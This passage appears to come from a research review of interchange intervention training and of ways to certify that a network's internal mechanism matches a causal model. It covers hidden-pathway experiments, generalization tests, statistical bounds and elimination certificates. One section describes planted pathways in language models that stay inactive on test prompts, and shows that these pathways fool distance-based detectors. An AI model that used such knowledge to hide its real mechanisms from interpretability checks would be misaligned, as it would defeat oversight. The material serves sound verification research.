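They also tried a version of the loss that compares only the directions assigned to causal variables. They tested it on artificial states from ten classes, with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. When they trained only on whether swaps gave the right answer, the earth mover's distance between swapped and ordinary states was 0.032 along the two features, and accuracy was 99.7%. Training on the new loss alone cut the distance to 0.007, with an accuracy of 99.88%. The new loss had a clearer advantage in accuracy when they fitted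 the alignment on one cluster of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the second cluster.

This suggests that divergence matters in practice, at least in a simple setting. But the loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Staying close to natural states isn't a complete safeguard either. Sutter and colleagues point out that a parasite feature can move a model into a state it visits naturally, but only from other inputs.

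### What training on swaps changes

All these experiments intervene on networks that were not trained for interventions. IIT changes the weights so that the network gives the right answers in swapped states. One could argue that this removes the problem, since those states are no longer unfamiliar and training has specified what the network should do in them.

For the AND network, this argument mostly holds. The base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0) give the swapped state (0.45, 0.50) before the update and (0.5012, 0.5512) after it. No input produces either state, and both are about 0.07 from the natural state for (1, 1). Training therefore changed the response to the swapped state without making the state more natural. But the network computes its answer from that state with the same weighted sum it uses on ordinary inputs, because it has no other way to compute one.

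A larger network could pass the swap tests in another way. Suppose we keep the original AND network's weights and add a part that raises the score by 0.2 whenever the two units sum to between 0.9 and 1.02. On ordinary inputs the sums are 1.05, 0.55, 0.50 and 0, so this part has no effect. In the six swaps that used to fail, the sum is 0.95 or 1.00, and the extra 0.2 makes the answer true. In the swaps that should give false, the sum is at most 0.60, so the part doesn't affect them. The new network passes all 32 swaps, just like the one that Geiger and colleagues trained, but it passes six of them only because of a part that no ordinary input activates.

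Training this network on swaps would have made the problem worse, because it would have removed the failures that showed the first unit didn't hold x₁ cleanly, without making the unit any cleaner.

Whether the network learns a shared route for ordinary and swapped inputs or a special response to swapped states probably depends on which is easier to learn. Weights that serve both kinds of input reduce both losses at once, which favours a shared route. But if the network already does its task well in some other way, adding a special response may take less change than rebuilding the route it uses. The ordinary task loss doesn't penalise this addition, because it has no effect on ordinary inputs.

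There is some evidence that optimisation uses hidden pathways when they are easier to exploit than the intended mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to models with about seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. Liu and Chen then trained swap directions by distributed alignment search. When the task was choosing "he" or "she" and the pathways were visible in the activity of single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the pathways. When the task was matching a verb to its subject, which GPT-2 represents more strongly, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17% to 76% in the larger models. Because Liu and Chen planted the pathways by hand and trained only the directions, the experiment shows that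 optimisation can exploit hidden pathways but doesn't show that IIT creates them.

### A test that could separate the two

Measuring how unusual a swapped state is does not settle whether the swap succeeded through the intended mechanism. In Liu and Chen's experiments, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than swaps that succeeded through the intended mechanism. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had ROC-AUCs of only 21% to 46% for detecting success through the planted pathway, below the 50% expected from guessing.

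Their alternative tests the neurons after the swap site. They record the range of each later neuron on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, repeat the swap while holding every later neuron within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears. For example, if the network answers C after a swap, they keep each later neuron within the range it had on real photographs of C. When the planted pathways drove single neurons outside their usual range, this test scored 82% to 100%.

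This test would also distinguish the two AND networks. Holding the added part at its ordinary value of zero brings back all six failures without changing any answer on ordinary inputs. The network that Geiger and colleagues trained has nothing to hold fixed between its two units and its output, so it still passes. The same test could detect a bird network that names birds by their overall look and uses its sites only when they conflict with that look, provided the route from the sites is inactive on ordinary photographs.

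The hard case is a pathway in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination of activations is new. The test scored 39% to 70% on such pathways in the three larger models. First moving the later activations onto nearby natural ones raised the score to between 73% and 85% in most cases, but it was still 48% for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen also applied the test to the four models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. When they barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement did so. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring about ordinary swaps in those models, but the same test caught no more than 2.6% of planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

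A network trained by IIT should also be tested in the other direction, by switching off whatever the swaps depend on and checking whether its answers to ordinary inputs get worse. If swaps stop working but those answers stay the same, the network probably has a separate response to swaps, although the same result could occur if another part of the network takes over on ordinary inputs.

Training could also discourage hidden pathways directly. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised swap directions that led to unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Adding such a penalty to IIT might push the network to use its ordinary route for swaps. But because the training would reward natural-looking activity, passing a test based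 on that activity would be weaker evidence than it would be without the penalty.

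## Carrying over to new inputs and new interventions

If training on interventions only fits a network to those interventions, its performance should fall sharply on inputs and interventions that weren't used in training. Researchers could test the bird network on new photographs from the same marsh, using the kind of swap it was trained on. They could also try a new kind of intervention, such as swapping wing colour and beak shape together, or use photographs from a forest, where the light and background are different. Success at one of these tests doesn't guarantee success at the others, and most published evidence comes from new inputs with familiar swaps.

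### Digits in places where training never showed them

In their 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues used a version of the digit puzzle that deliberately leaves some grids out of the training data. Each grid has four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A top-left digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training set has no grids with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. If all ten digits are equally common, about 29% of the possible grids remain.

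In the training grids, every digit is missing from one of the three places but appears in the other two. A network that recognised digits and followed the pointer could therefore solve the held-out test grids. An ordinarily trained network got 99.10% of the training grids right and none of the test grids. When the pointer selected the top right during training, the answer was never 1, 2 or 3, so the network could lower its loss by ruling those answers out, which would explain why it did worse than guessing.

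| Training | Right answers, training | Right answers, test | Swaps passed, training | Swaps passed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| IIT, swaps within a position | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT, swaps between positions as well | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Altered images, no internal swaps | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |

The network trained by IIT with swaps within a position passed 99.47% of swaps on the training data, more than any other network in the experiment. It still got nearly every test grid wrong, and it passed fewer test swaps than the ordinary network did. (A swap can turn an unfamiliar grid into a familiar one, which may be why both networks passed some test swaps.)

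This is the clearest case so far of a near-perfect fit that didn't transfer. Anyone who looked only at swaps on the training data would have preferred this network to the one that solved the puzzle. The result doesn't contradict the theorem about zero IIT loss, because the training data excluded most grids.

### Why swaps between positions helped

In the successful version of IIT, a source digit can replace a base digit in a different position. Geiger and colleagues call these replacements typed swaps because the four variables have the same type: each holds a digit from 0 to 9. The loss covers all 16 pairings of a source position with a base position, not only the four in which the positions match.

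Suppose the base grid has a 1 as its pointer and an 8 at the top right, and the source grid has a 2 at the bottom left. A typed swap replaces the activations for the base's top-right quadrant with those for the source's bottom-left quadrant. The pointer still selects the top right, so the causal model's answer is now 2. No training grid has a 2 at the top right, but this swap trains the network's later layers on that case.

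A swap within a position can't do this, because it can only bring in a top-right digit from another training grid, and that digit is never a 1, 2 or 3. Ordinary IIT therefore can't supply a value that never occurs at a site, but it can combine familiar site values in new ways. If the bird network had never seen species C, for example, swapping the wing colour of a D into an A would still give the A brown wings and a long beak, because both values already occur at their own sites.

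Typed swaps may have produced the improvement by teaching the network a general rule, that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears. Or they may only have filled the gap in the training data, so that the test grids were new images but the network had already trained on the same combinations of internal states. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A further experiment could train with all typed swaps except those that put a 2 at the top right, then test on grids with a 2 there. Success would be much better evidence of a general rule, because training would not have included a 2 in that position, through either an input or a swap.

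### Altering the images instead

An ordinary network that is never trained on the missing arrangements is a weak comparison for one that is trained on them through internal swaps. Geiger and colleagues included a fairer comparison that used data augmentation, which adds altered examples to a training set. They made new training images by copying a random quadrant of one grid into a random quadrant of another, and labelled the results with the causal model. This supplies the same missing arrangements as typed swaps do, but in the pixels rather than inside the network.

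The augmented network got 90.90% of the test grids right, three points fewer than typed IIT. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore doesn't require intervening inside the network. Geiger and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to a skewed mix of digits and positions that persists in the altered images. But typed swaps also change one quadrant at a time and draw on the same training grids, so they should produce a similar skew. The paper gives one figure per method on this task and doesn't report variation between training runs, so the three-point difference is weak evidence that internal swaps improve accuracy beyond what augmentation achieves.

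The best network was trained with typed IIT and a second objective, which trains small classifiers to read each digit from its quadrant and adjusts the network to make this easier. It got 96.01% of test grids right. A network trained with the second objective alone got 0%, so making the digits readable did not make the network use them correctly in new places.

### New combinations in a navigation task

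The second of the three experiments used the network that reads a command and plans a path to an object on a grid. Geiger and colleagues left four kinds of case out of training: commands about yellow squares, commands about small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and tasks that take more than ten actions. The network had still read thousands of commands about yellow circles and red squares. The scores measure how often the whole sequence of actions was right, averaged over three training runs.

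| Training | Yellow squares | Small cylinders | South-west targets | 11 to 13 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Reading objective | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| IIT | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| IIT and reading objective | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

IIT helped most with small cylinders. For yellow squares, it did about as well as the reading objective, which involves no swaps. On south-west targets, IIT alone passed only 5.24% of swaps.

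That failure is surprising, because the values at the sites were not new. One site holds the horizontal distance to the target and the other holds the vertical distance. Training included targets to the north-west and the south-east, so a swap could combine "west" from one with "south" from the other. The network may fail because the part that writes the actions can bypass the sites, using its direct access to the command and the grid. After a swap, the grid still shows the target in its original place, so the network never trains on a grid that shows a south-west target. If it relies partly on that direct access, training with the right site values is not enough.

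Geiger and colleagues report that aligning the same causal model with different parts of the network also changed generalization substantially. A good causal model therefore doesn't ensure generalization by itself.

### When generalization and the intended site come apart

In the third experiment, BERT had to predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The causal model first computes how the two verb phrases relate, then uses that relation to compare the full sentences. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". Earlier researchers had reached about 90% accuracy on the test sentences with ordinary training.

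With IIT at a suitable layer, accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy were both close to 100%. Data augmentation, which replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, also gave perfect accuracy on the test sentences, but very low interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a model needs IIT to be both accurate and interpretable on this task.

The result shows that a network can generalize perfectly without holding the intended variable at the chosen site. The augmented network may still use the intended method and compute the same relation somewhere else, since nothing in its training encouraged it to keep the relation at that one word. In the digit puzzle, where the sites were close to the image, augmentation also gave high interchange intervention accuracy.

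As with swap tests, success on new inputs is stronger evidence of the mechanism when fewer networks without it succeed. The made-up bird network had a 79% chance of having the field guide's structure after it passed a swap test it had trained on. Suppose it now passes a test on new birds, which 90% of networks with the structure pass. If only 20% of the others pass, the probability that it has the structure rises to about 94%. If 80% of the others pass, through augmentation or some other shortcut, the probability rises only to about 81%.

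In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022) trained a six-layer language model to imitate a twelve-layer one, which served as the causal model. They added a loss that made the two respond alike to matching swaps. On new text from the same source, the added loss lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts missing words, from 15.69 to 13.45. It also raised the average score on a set of language tasks from 75.80 to 77.14. But Wu and colleagues measured only performance, not how well the two models agreed under new swaps. Their results leave open whether the loss helped because the small model copied the large one's inner structure or because it gave the small model more to learn from.

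A network can also have the intended structure and still generalize badly if the causal model is wrong. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used IIT to predict blood sugar in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The causal model came from a standard simulator with 13 variables, such as the amount of insulin in the liver. Some variables affect each other in loops, so Esponera and Cinà removed a few terms to make the simulator fit the method.

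When this amended simulator supplied both the causal model and the right answers, IIT lowered the prediction error for 30 test patients at every time tested, from 30 minutes to two hours after a meal. With the original simulator, no network design improved on every measure at every time. Esponera and Cinà could not test whether the differences were statistically significant, but we would expect this contrast if IIT helps only as far as the causal model is true of the data. They warn that IIT will train a mistaken causal model into a network just as readily as a correct one.

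### New kinds of intervention

Researchers have tested new kinds of intervention much less than new inputs. Training can fail to carry over to new interventions, as when partial corrections harm concept models trained on full ones. The best example of success comes from a study of spelling.

Many language models process text as tokens, not letters, so their input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) assigned 16 of a layer's 512 activations to each letter of a token, then used IIT with typed swaps to train the model to represent the letters there. For instance, copying the activations for "d" in "def" over those for "c" in "abc" should change the reversed word from "cba" to "dba".

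The model had no representation for letters in tokens missing from training, so the researchers averaged the activations for each letter over 2,000 training examples. To reverse an unfamiliar token such as "stressed" at test time, they gave the model familiar tokens instead and overwrote the activations at those tokens' letter sites with the averages for s, t, r and so on.

| Task | Familiar tokens, ordinary | Familiar tokens, IIT | New tokens, ordinary | New tokens, IIT |
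|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing letters | 49.29% | 59.72% | 0.25% | 28.01% |
| Unscrambling words | 97.80% | 98.97% | 2.91% | 72.63% |

Training had replaced the activations for one letter at a time with activations from a real input. The test replaced the activations for all the letters at once, using averages that no single input had produced. Most of the remaining activations belonged to unrelated tokens, yet the model often gave the right answer. This is good evidence that the later layers had learned to use the letter sites in a general way, rather than only to handle the swaps from training.

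The gains on new tokens are weaker evidence about how the model reads. The model never processed these tokens, because Huang and colleagues spelled them out for it. The ordinary model couldn't be given the same help because it had no letter sites. The gains were also uneven. On correcting misspelled words with new tokens, accuracy rose only from 63.21% to 63.91%. Models that read letters directly did far better at reversal, scoring 97% to 99% on new tokens.

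Another way to prepare for new interventions is to train on a very wide range of them. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) built a system that explains the decisions of an image-and-text classifier. They used IIT to make part of the system respond as the classifier does, swapping a random 20% of neurons at each step. After 50 steps, the chance that a given neuron has never been swapped is about 1 in 70,000. But a layer of only 100 neurons has more than 10²⁰ sets of 20, so nearly all possible swaps will still be new.

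In all these studies, the researchers supplied the structure that the network had to match. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* describes a setup in which a learner receives only a list of interventions and their effects. The experimenters know which components are critical or redundant but use this only for scoring. If the learner can predict the effects of interventions it has not seen, it must have found some regularity in the network for itself, which success at IIT doesn't require.

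### Swaps compared with real edits

A swap is supposed to stand for a change in the input. One can check this by actually changing the input. A dataset that allows this check contains 2,299 original restaurant reviews, along with versions in which people changed the writer's opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance and tried to leave everything else alone.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained one network to predict how such an edit to a review would change another network's rating. In one version, they used IIT to give each of the four topics its own site. To predict the effect of making the food bad, they copied the food site from any review that complained about the food. On test reviews, the error for BERT was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier methods.

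A second version received an extra input token that meant, for example, "the food is bad", instead of having a separate internal site for each topic. Its error was also 0.45, so predicting the effects of edits on new reviews doesn't require such sites.

The two versions differed more when Wu and colleagues measured how well each network predicted its own response to an edit. For networks based on GPT-2 and trained without the human edits, the error was 0.41 with IIT and 0.55 with the extra token. With the human edits, the errors were closer, at 0.36 and 0.38 respectively.

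This comparison is relevant to ordinary use because the network processes the edited review without any intervention. If swapping the food site has the same effect as editing what the review says about the food, the site is more likely to play the same role in both cases. But training pushed both responses towards the same target, so they could match even if the network computed them in different ways. A more direct test would be to hold the food site at its original value while the network processes the edited review. If the rating still changed as much, the edit must have affected it through another part of the network.

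### Corrections on noisy images and new backgrounds

Concept models have a similar problem when the images change. A doctor's corrections should be most useful when she can read a grainy x-ray that the network can't. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al.) tests whether corrections still help on images with random black and white specks.

In a plain bottleneck, correcting every concept works as well on noisy images as on clean ones, because the predictor then receives only the corrected values. On a set of everyday photographs, accuracy after all corrections was 89.31% for both. The network's structure guarantees this result, so it does not show whether the encoder still recognises the concepts.

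After all corrections, a concept embedding model did slightly better on the clean photographs, at about 91%, but its accuracy on the noisy ones was about 75%. Correcting a concept selects a vector that is still computed from the image, so if noise distorts the extra information in that vector, the distortion remains even when every concept is right. This extra information makes up for missing concepts on familiar images, but it can cause wrong predictions on unfamiliar ones, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

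Their remedy is to let through less of this information when the model is unsure. Each concept has a fixed vector g, which is the same for all images, and an addition r(x) that depends on the image x. The model uses

g + (1 − H(p))·r(x),

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. If p is 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 and the addition disappears. If p is 0.9, about 53% of it remains. This works only if the model is in fact less certain about strange images, as it was in these experiments. A model that is confidently wrong about a new kind of image would let the misleading information through.

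On animal photographs with an incomplete set of concepts, correcting every concept brought the new model to 98.00% accuracy on clean images and 83.74% on noisy ones. It did far better than the embedding models on the noisy images, but corrections can't close the remaining 14-point gap between clean and noisy images.

They also tried a version of the bird data in which the background predicts the species during training but not in the test, like the rocks behind species A. When some concepts were missing and the test backgrounds no longer matched the species, the new model's accuracy after all corrections was more than ten points higher than the intervention-aware model's. The intervention-aware model had trained extensively on corrections, but always with backgrounds that predicted the species. Its good response to corrections depended partly on those backgrounds, which had nothing to do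 with the concepts.

### Predicting which new inputs will go wrong

An accuracy score on new inputs doesn't show whether the network used the intended sites to get its correct answers. A more informative test is to use the sites to predict which answers will be wrong. If the bird network works from wing colour and beak shape, it should misidentify a forest bird when one of those sites has the wrong value, and the error should be the one the field guide implies. For example, if it calls an A a C, its wing-colour site should be in the state for brown.

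Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this kind of prediction on language models that had not been trained on interventions. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods uses interventions to check whether the model has computed the key variables for a given input. The other reads the values of those variables from the model's activations. Both predicted well whether the model would answer correctly on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, both did better than methods that used features without regard to their causal role.

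These results give some support to the idea that a mechanism found by intervention remains informative when the inputs change. They may not hold for IIT, because a network trained to have certain sites may depend on them less than a network that developed them to do its task. But the same test would work for IIT, and it would catch cases that accuracy misses. If the bird network named forest birds correctly while its wing-colour site held the wrong colour, that would be evidence that it was using something else.

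## What a finite set of interventions can certify

Researchers cannot run every possible intervention, so certifying means using the results of tested interventions to prove a statement about untested ones, under stated assumptions. The two main ways to do this are to use a random sample to bound how often the network fails, and to eliminate candidate mechanisms until the remaining ones all make the same predictions.

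### Bounding the average failure rate

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee treats interchange intervention accuracy as an estimate of an average. Before testing, the evaluator declares how to draw inputs and interventions and how to score each test between 0 and 1. For the bird network, the evaluator could randomly draw two marsh photographs and one of the two sites, make the swap, and score 1 if the predicted species is wrong. The average score over all possible draws is the true failure rate.

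Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the average of n independent scores misses the true average by more than e with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ne²). If we accept a probability d of being wrong, we can solve for the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(2/d) is about 3.69. A margin of five percentage points requires 738 tests, a margin of one point requires 18,445, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires about 1.8 million. The size of the network and the number of possible swaps don't appear in the formula, so 18,445 tests are enough for a one-point margin whether there are 100 million swaps or 100 billion.

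However, the proof assumes that the evaluator draws the test swaps independently of the network. Swaps used in IIT training don't meet this assumption, because training fitted the network's weights to them.

If the network rarely fails, an exact calculation for pass-or-fail scores needs far fewer tests. A network that fails 1% of swaps has just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of passing 299 random swaps in a row. If a network passes all 299, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

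In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty measures on ten simulated systems, each with a known explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only when they also tested the variables that the explanation leaves out. The researchers report that their own score can converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions, so 30 may be enough to expose a badly broken explanation. But 30 interventions don't establish a low failure rate, because Hoeffding's bound for 30 tests has a margin of 25 percentage points. Méloux and colleagues also note that even perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't certify causal abstraction in general, because it compares only outputs, and intermediate variables may still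 disagree.

### Checking more than once

Hoeffding's bound applies to one look at the results, after a number of tests fixed in advance. But an evaluator may look after every hundred swaps and stop once the score seems good enough. Each look is another chance to stop when the score is high by luck, so the overall risk of a false certificate rises above 5%.

One solution is to divide the 5% among all possible looks at the results. Asiaee allows an error probability of 6d/(π²n²) after n tests, where d is the 5% total. This gives 3.0% for the first test, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third, and the sum over an unlimited number of tests is 5%. The resulting bound is valid whenever the evaluator stops, but it is wider. After 18,445 tests the margin is 2.5 points instead of one, and reaching one point takes about 139,000 tests.

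A more efficient method uses imaginary bets. For each possible failure rate, the evaluator bets against that rate on every test, using only earlier results to set the stake. If the rate is the true one, the evaluator's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the evaluator can reject the rate if the capital grows that much. The method works best when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

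Choosing the best of several results creates a similar problem. For example, researchers may use IIT to train several networks, each with the site in a different layer, and report the one that scores highest. A simple correction is to divide d by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a margin of one point, the number of tests needed for each rises less than threefold, from 18,445 to about 53,000.

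An evaluator may also want to concentrate on swaps that look likely to fail. This would distort the average. Asiaee corrects for it by giving those swaps less weight, so a swap drawn twice as often as declared counts half as much. But concentrating on likely failures didn't make testing faster in a comparison on a digit classifier, with five runs per method. Certifying that a smaller network matched the full one on at least 90% of swaps took a median of 3,800 tests when the evaluator kept updating the sampling towards past failures, and 1,217 when sampling was purely random. Random sampling had the lower median, at 88 tests against 118, even when the goal was to show that another smaller network fell short of 70%, in tests that swapped more neurons at a time.

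### Changing the swaps changes the claim

The digit classifier's second hidden layer had 512 neurons. Asiaee reduced this layer to 64, 128 or 256 neurons in four ways and tested whether each smaller network responded to swaps as the full one did. The smaller network plays the role of the causal model in IIT, though neither network was trained on swaps. Each test swapped each retained neuron with probability p.

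Each test swaps each of the 256 neurons with probability p, which averages 128 neurons when p is 0.5 and about 26 when p is 0.1. When p was 0.5, none of the 12 smaller networks could be certified as 90% faithful, and the highest estimate was 68.9%. When p was 0.1, the network with that estimate scored 99.0%. The betting method certified it as at least 90% faithful after 64 tests, and the simpler bound did so after 1,141. Whether the smaller network counts as faithful therefore depends on how many neurons each test swaps.

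Measured fidelity can also depend on the score used. In one comparison with p at 0.5, fidelity was 67.4% when scored by counting matching labels and 57.8% when scored by comparing the full output probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With p at 0.2 or below, the choice of score made no detectable difference.

Asiaee's second experiment used GPT-2 Small on the task of naming who receives something. Each test copied the activations of a few attention heads from the original sentence into a run on the same sentence with altered names, then measured how much of the model's original preference for the right name this restored. Five circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored 95.9% to 97.2% of that preference on average. The betting method certified that all five restored at least 90%, after 102 to 118 tests each. The simpler bound needed 1,875 tests for the 13-head circuit and could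 not certify the 3-head circuit within 2,000.

These are strong results about restoring a preference, but they don't identify a single mechanism. A circuit of 3 heads and one of 13 both pass the same threshold, so passing it doesn't show which heads the model uses.

A network can also have high average accuracy and still fail every time on one kind of swap. The bird network has 32 kinds. If they are equally common and the network always fails one but gets the rest right, its accuracy is 96.9%. A certificate of at least 95% would then be true, but someone who relies on the failing kind would be wrong every time. The certificate also does not cover forest photographs, or swaps of both sites at once, unless the evaluator included them in the declared distribution.

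*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in claims about a model's mechanisms. Confidence intervals address that instability, but they don't show whether the score measures the right thing. Asiaee says explicitly that the method reliably estimates a causal quantity but does not identify whether the proposed abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

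### Certifying by elimination

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, by Khanzadeh and colleagues, presents Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), a method that can rule out every failure within a stated range but requires a stronger assumption.

In their two-colour experiment, each image has three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right if it is large. The network should output 1 if the selected digit is large. In every image available for observation, the large digits are red and the small ones green.

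Each network has one internal unit per digit, with a value of 0 or 1. A unit might respond to a large shape, to red ink, only to both together, or to either one. With four possibilities for each of three units, there are 64 candidate mechanisms. All 64 fit every observed image, because in those images a digit has a large shape exactly when its ink is red.

An intervention can recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size, and each change costs 1. Some tests also allow the researcher to set an internal unit directly. The radius is the highest total cost that the certificate has to cover. For a given image, ISS then proceeds as follows:

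1. Start with all the candidates that fit the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention within the radius for which two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. Make that intervention on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the radius separates any two remaining candidates.

Suppose the pointer is a small green digit. One candidate mechanism has a unit that responds to the pointer's shape, and another has a unit that responds to its colour. If recolouring the pointer red makes the network use the right digit instead of the left, and those two digits differ in size, the output changes, which rules out the shape candidate.

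With a radius of 2 and changes only to the image, there are 21 possible interventions. ISS never needed more than six. Each output is 0 or 1, so an intervention can at best halve the number of candidates, and it takes six halvings to get from 64 to one.

By the soundness theorem, if the network's true mechanism is among the starting candidates, then every candidate left at the end agrees with the network on every allowed intervention within the radius. This holds because the true mechanism always predicts the network's output correctly, so ISS never discards it. When ISS stops, no allowed intervention within the radius separates any two remaining candidates. Since the true mechanism is one of them, the others agree with it on all these interventions.

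Unlike a statistical certificate, this one has no 5% chance of error. The researcher can check the stopping rule without knowing the true mechanism, because the rule depends only on the remaining candidates' predictions. In the two-colour experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every intervention within the radius. Every certificate held in the 53,496 runs where the true mechanism was among the candidates.

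ISS can leave several candidate mechanisms, since two different mechanisms may agree on everything within the radius. It then certifies the predictions they share but does not distinguish between them. A larger radius might separate them.

### Why observation cannot replace intervention

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that additional ordinary data cannot replace interventions when the data never contain the cases on which the candidates differ.

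In the two-colour experiment, a candidate whose units all respond to shape and one whose units all respond to ink predict different outputs for 50% of interventions that change one thing about an image. A learner that only observes receives the same data from both candidates, so it must give the same answer for both. Wherever the candidates differ, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The learner's error rates for the two therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more.

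More images of the same kind don't lower this limit. Recording the internal units on those images doesn't either, because the units take the same values under both candidates. A probe on ordinary inputs has this weakness. The theorem doesn't apply to data that break the link between shape and ink, and even a small share of such images helps. When one digit in ten had the other colour of ink, ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 images got 3% of single changes wrong, compared with 50% when shape and ink always matched.

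### The experiment with graded hues

A separate experiment replaced the two colours with a range of hues from 0 (green) to 1 (red). In the observed images, large digits had hues from 0.75 to 1 and small digits had hues from 0 to 0.25. Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited one digit's hue or size, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The networks had learned to label images purely by hue, and such labels disagree with the shape-based ones about as often.

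To test certification, the researchers built other networks with a single internal value between −1 and 1 for each digit. Each value can depend on any mixture of shape and hue, so there are now infinitely many candidates. They described each candidate by 72 numbers and used an exact optimisation method to check whether any two remaining candidates could differ by more than a tolerance of 0.05 in the output probability. ISS stops when no two could.

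Recolouring a digit adds the change in its hue to the size of an intervention, and replacing a digit adds 1. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers combined hue changes of up to 0.5 but no replacements. At that radius, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify about 212 possible ones. At a radius of 1, it needed an average of 37.6 to certify about 757.

The true mechanism was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was true across all 1,728 runs. For the other 4%, the researchers had set the candidates' limits too narrowly, and 12% of the certificates were false.

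This is a large saving, although 212 interventions are few enough to run in full, as the researchers did to check the certificates. Each certificate covers only one image. To make a claim about a whole collection, an evaluator would have to certify a random sample of images and add a statistical bound on the rest. The networks were also unusually convenient because they had one known unit per digit. Without such units, researchers would first have to find an alignment, and the certificate would also depend on it.

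### When every candidate makes the same mistake

The soundness theorem fails if the true mechanism isn't on the list of candidates, and the procedure may not reveal this. Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this problem using bypass networks, in which the pointer affects the output only through a separate encoder. Setting the pointer unit by hand changes nothing, but under every candidate mechanism it would change which digit the network uses.

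ISS runs only interventions for which the candidates predict different outputs. All the candidates predict the same effect for the pointer unit, so ISS never runs the swap that would expose the bypass. It can also draw false conclusions from the interventions it does run. In one two-colour run, ISS set the pointer unit to get information about the left digit. The network kept using the right digit, so its output stayed the same. ISS treated the unchanged output as information about the left digit, discarded the wrong candidates and issued a false certificate.

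In the experiment with graded hues, when the allowed interventions included setting the pointer unit, 97% of runs on bypass networks ended in a false certificate at radius 1, compared with 37% at radius 0.5. Twenty random interventions that ISS had not used exposed 69% of the false certificates at radius 1. In the two-colour experiment, every certificate for a bypass network was false at radius 2, and twenty random checks exposed 93% of them.

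The remaining 31% in the graded version are troubling because those certificates had passed both the elimination procedure and a separate set of checks. The number of random checks needed depends on how often the surviving candidates are wrong. If they are wrong on about 5% of the allowed interventions, twenty checks have a 64% chance of finding an error, and about 60 are needed for a 95% chance. The figure of 299 swaps comes from the same kind of calculation. Random tests are useful even to someone who prefers elimination, because they can catch a mistake that all the candidates share.

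When the researchers allowed only changes to the image, every certificate for the bypass networks was correct in both experiments. The candidates correctly described how the output responds to an edited image, even though they were wrong about the route inside the network. That is enough for someone who only needs the network to respond dependably to such edits.

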